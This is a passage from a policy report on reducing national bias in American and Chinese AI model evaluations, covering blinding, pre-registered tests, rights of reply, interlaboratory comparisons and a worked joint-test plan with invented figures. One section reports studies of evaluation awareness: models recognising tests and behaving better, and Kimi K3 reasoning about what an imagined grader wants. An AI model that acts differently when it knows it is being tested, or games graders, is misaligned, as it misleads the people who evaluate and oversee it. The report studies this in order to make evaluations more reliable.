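Analysts can also guess identities from the results. Anyone who has followed CAISI's work would suspect that a model with high scores in mathematics and low scores in hacking is DeepSeek's. To prevent this, the operator can shuffle the codes separately for each benchmark, so that "model A" might be an American model on one benchmark and a Chinese model on the next. The analyst can still spot broken runs but can't see which model is ahead overall.

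The operators can't be blind to which model they are testing, because they have to install each one and choose its settings. The main danger is that they will investigate a surprisingly low score for the home model but accept a similar score for the foreign model. A written rule can limit this, for example by requiring a rerun whenever the log shows a crash or a cut-off answer, whichever model produced it.

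### Models that recognise a test

A model may also detect that it is being tested and behave better than in ordinary use. If American and Chinese models do this to different degrees, even a fair evaluator could publish a misleading comparison.

*EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026), co-written by staff of the British institute, gave 12 models records of tests and of real use and asked them to tell the two apart. The score was how often a model rated a random test as more test-like than a random real conversation, so guessing gives 0.5 and perfect judgement gives 1. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026) confirmed the ability in a study of 37 open models from seven families.

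Results that compare the two countries point in different directions:

| Source of the figures | American models | Chinese models |
|---|---|---|
| Neo Research, score on fictional scenarios | Claude 4.5 Opus: nearly 80% | Kimi K2.6: 60% |
| LatchBio, share of biology runs that mention the test set-up | Claude Sonnet 5: 28%; GPT-5.6 models: 10–14%; Grok 4.5: 0% | Kimi K3: 61% |

Neo Research, a laboratory in Singapore, used scenarios that threaten a model's goals or continued operation. Chow (2026) reported in *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to ‘game’ safety tests* that Chinese models went from almost no awareness of being tested to nearly the American level within months. The figure for Kimi K2.6 comes from Constantin (2026), *Chinese AI models are learning to detect safety tests*.

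The second row comes from LatchBio's *Surfacing Benchmark-Maxxing in Kimi-K3*. Kimi K3 often reasoned about what a "grader" would want, even when nothing in the task mentioned one. LatchBio searched the models' written reasoning for keywords, so it would count a model as unaware if the model recognised a test but didn't write that down. LatchBio suspects that other models are less likely than Kimi K3 to write this down.

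Recognising a test doesn't always raise the score. In LatchBio's benchmarks, runs in which the model mentioned the test tended to score lower and used about four times as many tokens. Hard questions could cause both the long reasoning and the low scores. Still, a fixed token limit would put a model that behaves this way at a greater disadvantage.

Evaluators can't completely hide from a model that it is being tested. Li and colleagues recommend publishing how recognisable each benchmark is alongside its results. For a national comparison, evaluators should measure this separately for each model, using questions suited to that model. Li and colleagues found that a fixed set of questions could understate a model's ability to recognise tests by up to 0.08 on their scale.

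### Commitments, replies and open records

CAISI says it chose its benchmarks for DeepSeek V4 before seeing the results, but readers can't verify this. It could publish the list in advance, along with the comparison models and the weight given to each benchmark. For a secret test, it could publish a hash, a short string calculated from the test file that would no longer match if anyone altered the file. This takes almost no work. Evaluators who later need to drop a faulty test or add a new one can mark the change. Publishing these choices in advance can't stop an evaluator from choosing a slanted set of tests.

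A right of reply would help most with elicitation, especially for Chinese developers, who have little contact with CAISI. CAISI could send each developer the settings it used and some of the model's failed attempts, and allow five working days for a response. A developer might use the time to lobby or stall, so CAISI should keep the final decision, publish on a fixed date and print the reply beside the results.

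Publishing transcripts, the full records of what a model did, lets outsiders look for mistakes that nobody has thought to report. LatchBio noticed Kimi K3's imaginary graders only by reading transcripts. Evaluators would first have to remove working attacks and dangerous biology, which takes expert time. Publishing old questions also lets developers train on them. An evaluator could limit this problem by replacing a quarter of its questions after each round.

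### Methods from measurement laboratories

National measurement institutes face a similar problem when they check each other's kilogram standards. They send the same object from one laboratory to the next, measure it independently and compare the results. Both NIST, which is CAISI's parent agency, and China's National Institute of Metrology take part in such comparisons, so the US and Chinese governments already accept this kind of check on physical measurements.

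An open-weight model is in some ways a better object to pass around than a metal weight, because every laboratory can have an identical copy. Each would report a score and a margin of error, and the organiser would then calculate:

E = (x₁ − x₂) / √(U₁² + U₂²)

Here x₁ and x₂ are two laboratories' scores, and U₁ and U₂ are their 95 percent margins of error. If E is above 1 or below −1, the laboratories disagree by more than their margins allow. For example, the American and British institutes' reading scores for Llama 3.1 differed by 9.4 points. If each had claimed a margin of 2 points, E would be 9.4/√8, or 3.3, and at least one of them would have had to explain what its margin left out. To look for national bias, laboratories would all test the same two models, one from each country, and use the same method to compare their measurements of one model's lead over the other.

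A related safeguard is accreditation, in which an outside body inspects a laboratory against a standard, usually ISO/IEC 17025, which covers technical competence, record-keeping and impartiality. AI benchmarks go out of date within months, so an accreditor would do better to approve a laboratory's procedures than any particular test. Accreditation would help more against careless elicitation than against a biased choice of benchmarks, because an accredited laboratory can still competently run a slanted test.

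If researchers can estimate an evaluator's bias, they could also subtract it from published scores. NIST argues in its publication AI 800-3 that evaluations are more valid when evaluators explicitly adopt a statistical model, and a correction would certainly need one. A noisy estimate calls for a smaller correction:

correction = estimated bias × τ² / (τ² + s²)

The correction is the estimated combined bias multiplied by τ²/(τ² + s²), where s is the standard error of the estimate and τ is how much bias typically varies between pairs of evaluators. If the estimated bias is 8 points, s is 6 and τ is 4, the multiplier is 16/(16 + 36), or 0.31, and the correction is about 2.5 points. The formula assumes that bias averages zero across pairs. Nobody knows τ for AI institutes, and evaluators who expected a correction could exaggerate their scores to offset it. For now, it would be more honest to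 publish the uncorrected scores with a range for possible bias.

### A verdict within 72 hours

Most of these remedies take time, and some American analysts want faster evaluations. Remler proposes that the Commerce Department publish a national security assessment within 72 hours of each major Chinese release and give classified findings to officials within 96 hours. CAISI would announce in advance which developers and systems it planned to test, and would use a standard set of tests covering at least hijacking, jailbreaks and censorship. Congress would provide $10–20 million a year for this work alone, at least as much as CAISI's whole current budget.

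CAISI has never published an assessment that quickly. Its report on DeepSeek V4 and the joint report on Kimi K3 each took a week, and it finished its GLM-5.2 assessment 22 days after the model's release. Remler argues that even a preliminary assessment would be more useful than none while American companies adopt Chinese models. A deadline would also make it harder for officials to hold back finished results, as they did with R1.

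Speed could reduce some kinds of bias. If officials announce a fixed set of tests and a list of developers in advance, they have little room to pick what suits them. But the three required tests cover subjects on which CAISI had already found Chinese models weak, and three days is too short to get a developer's reply or fix a faulty installation. First verdicts also tend to persist, as the twelvefold hijacking figure did.

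Remler also argues that policymakers should ask what Chinese models can do, not how far they trail American ones. A model that can carry out a cyberattack unaided is dangerous even if an American model is better. Assessing capabilities this way would avoid some disputes about comparisons, but it wouldn't remove bias, because an evaluator could still set the threshold where a Chinese model fails and an American one passes. Publishing the threshold and applying it to both models would expose that choice.

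A reasonable compromise is to publish in two stages. Within 72 hours, CAISI could release results, marked as provisional, from automatically scored tests it had already committed to using. A full report with blind grading and the developer's reply would follow a few weeks later.

Even a careful American evaluation may not persuade Chinese readers. Huxiu (2026), a Chinese news site, published a translation of Remler's report with a foreword that called the report a product of "confrontational" thinking. The foreword said the claimed security threats served to lobby the American government to suppress China.

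### A worked comparison of two models

Amazon's Ergo and Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro would be good subjects for a first joint test. They were the best American and Chinese open-weight models at the start of December 2026, and every team could run identical copies. Suppose CAISI, Beijing-AISI and Singapore's institute agreed to compare them:

1. **Question.** The teams agree to measure how many software, mathematics and science tasks each model solves, and how many malicious requests it refuses. A high score is favourable on both.
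2. **Tests.** Each team supplies 400 unused tasks that a program can check and 100 malicious requests, and publishes hashes of both. The teams then exchange them. Neither developer can train on the questions, because the weights are already fixed.
3. **Set-up.** Amazon and Moonshot choose the settings for their own models, using practice tasks and equal budgets. Each team contributes ten jailbreaks. A random draw pairs one with each malicious request, and both models face the same pairs.
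4. **Runs.** Every team runs both models on all 1,200 tasks and 300 requests, and follows the same rule about reruns.
5. **Grading.** Programs check the tasks. An American and a Chinese grader separately mark each response to a malicious request without knowing which model wrote it, and a Singaporean grader settles disagreements.
6. **Analysis.** The teams publish their calculations and test them on shuffled data before anyone reveals the codes.
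7. **Reply.** The developers get five working days to point out errors.
8. **Publication.** All three teams release the same tables on the same day, with the transcripts and any questions that are safe to share.

The 1,200 tasks require 7,200 runs. Even if each run cost $12.50, the amount UK AISI spent per task with Opus 4.5, the total would be $90,000, less than 1 percent of CAISI's yearly budget. Staff time would cost more. If the teams already had unused questions, the whole process might take five weeks.

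The results for the tasks might look like this. The invented figures show Kimi K3.1 Pro's lead over Ergo, in percentage points:

| | American-written tasks | Chinese-written tasks | Singaporean-written tasks | All tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| American team | 1 | 9 | 5 | 5 |
| Chinese team | 5 | 13 | 9 | 9 |
| Singaporean team | 2 | 10 | 6 | 6 |

If the American and Chinese teams had each run only their own tasks, they would have reported leads of 1 and 13 points. In the full table, the two teams differ by 4 points on the same tasks, which is their combined home bias. The other 8 points of the 12-point disagreement come from who wrote the tasks.

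With about 70 percent of tasks solved and a correlation of 0.5 between runs, the 4-point difference has a standard error of 1.9 points and a 95 percent interval of 0.3 to 7.7. This interval accounts only for chance variation on the tasks, so ordinary differences between the two teams' equipment or software could still explain the 4-point difference. The 8-point difference might reflect a slanted choice of tasks or different views of which skills matter. But Kimi K3.1 Pro leads in all nine combinations, so both governments could accept that it did better on these tasks while disagreeing about how much better.

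A closed American model would make the comparison harder. The Chinese and Singaporean teams would have to send their questions to its developer or persuade everyone to trust an enclave. The teams would also need to test it with the developer's filters on and off. Anthropic and OpenAI have allowed this for CAISI and UK AISI but would probably be much less willing to allow it for an institute in Beijing.
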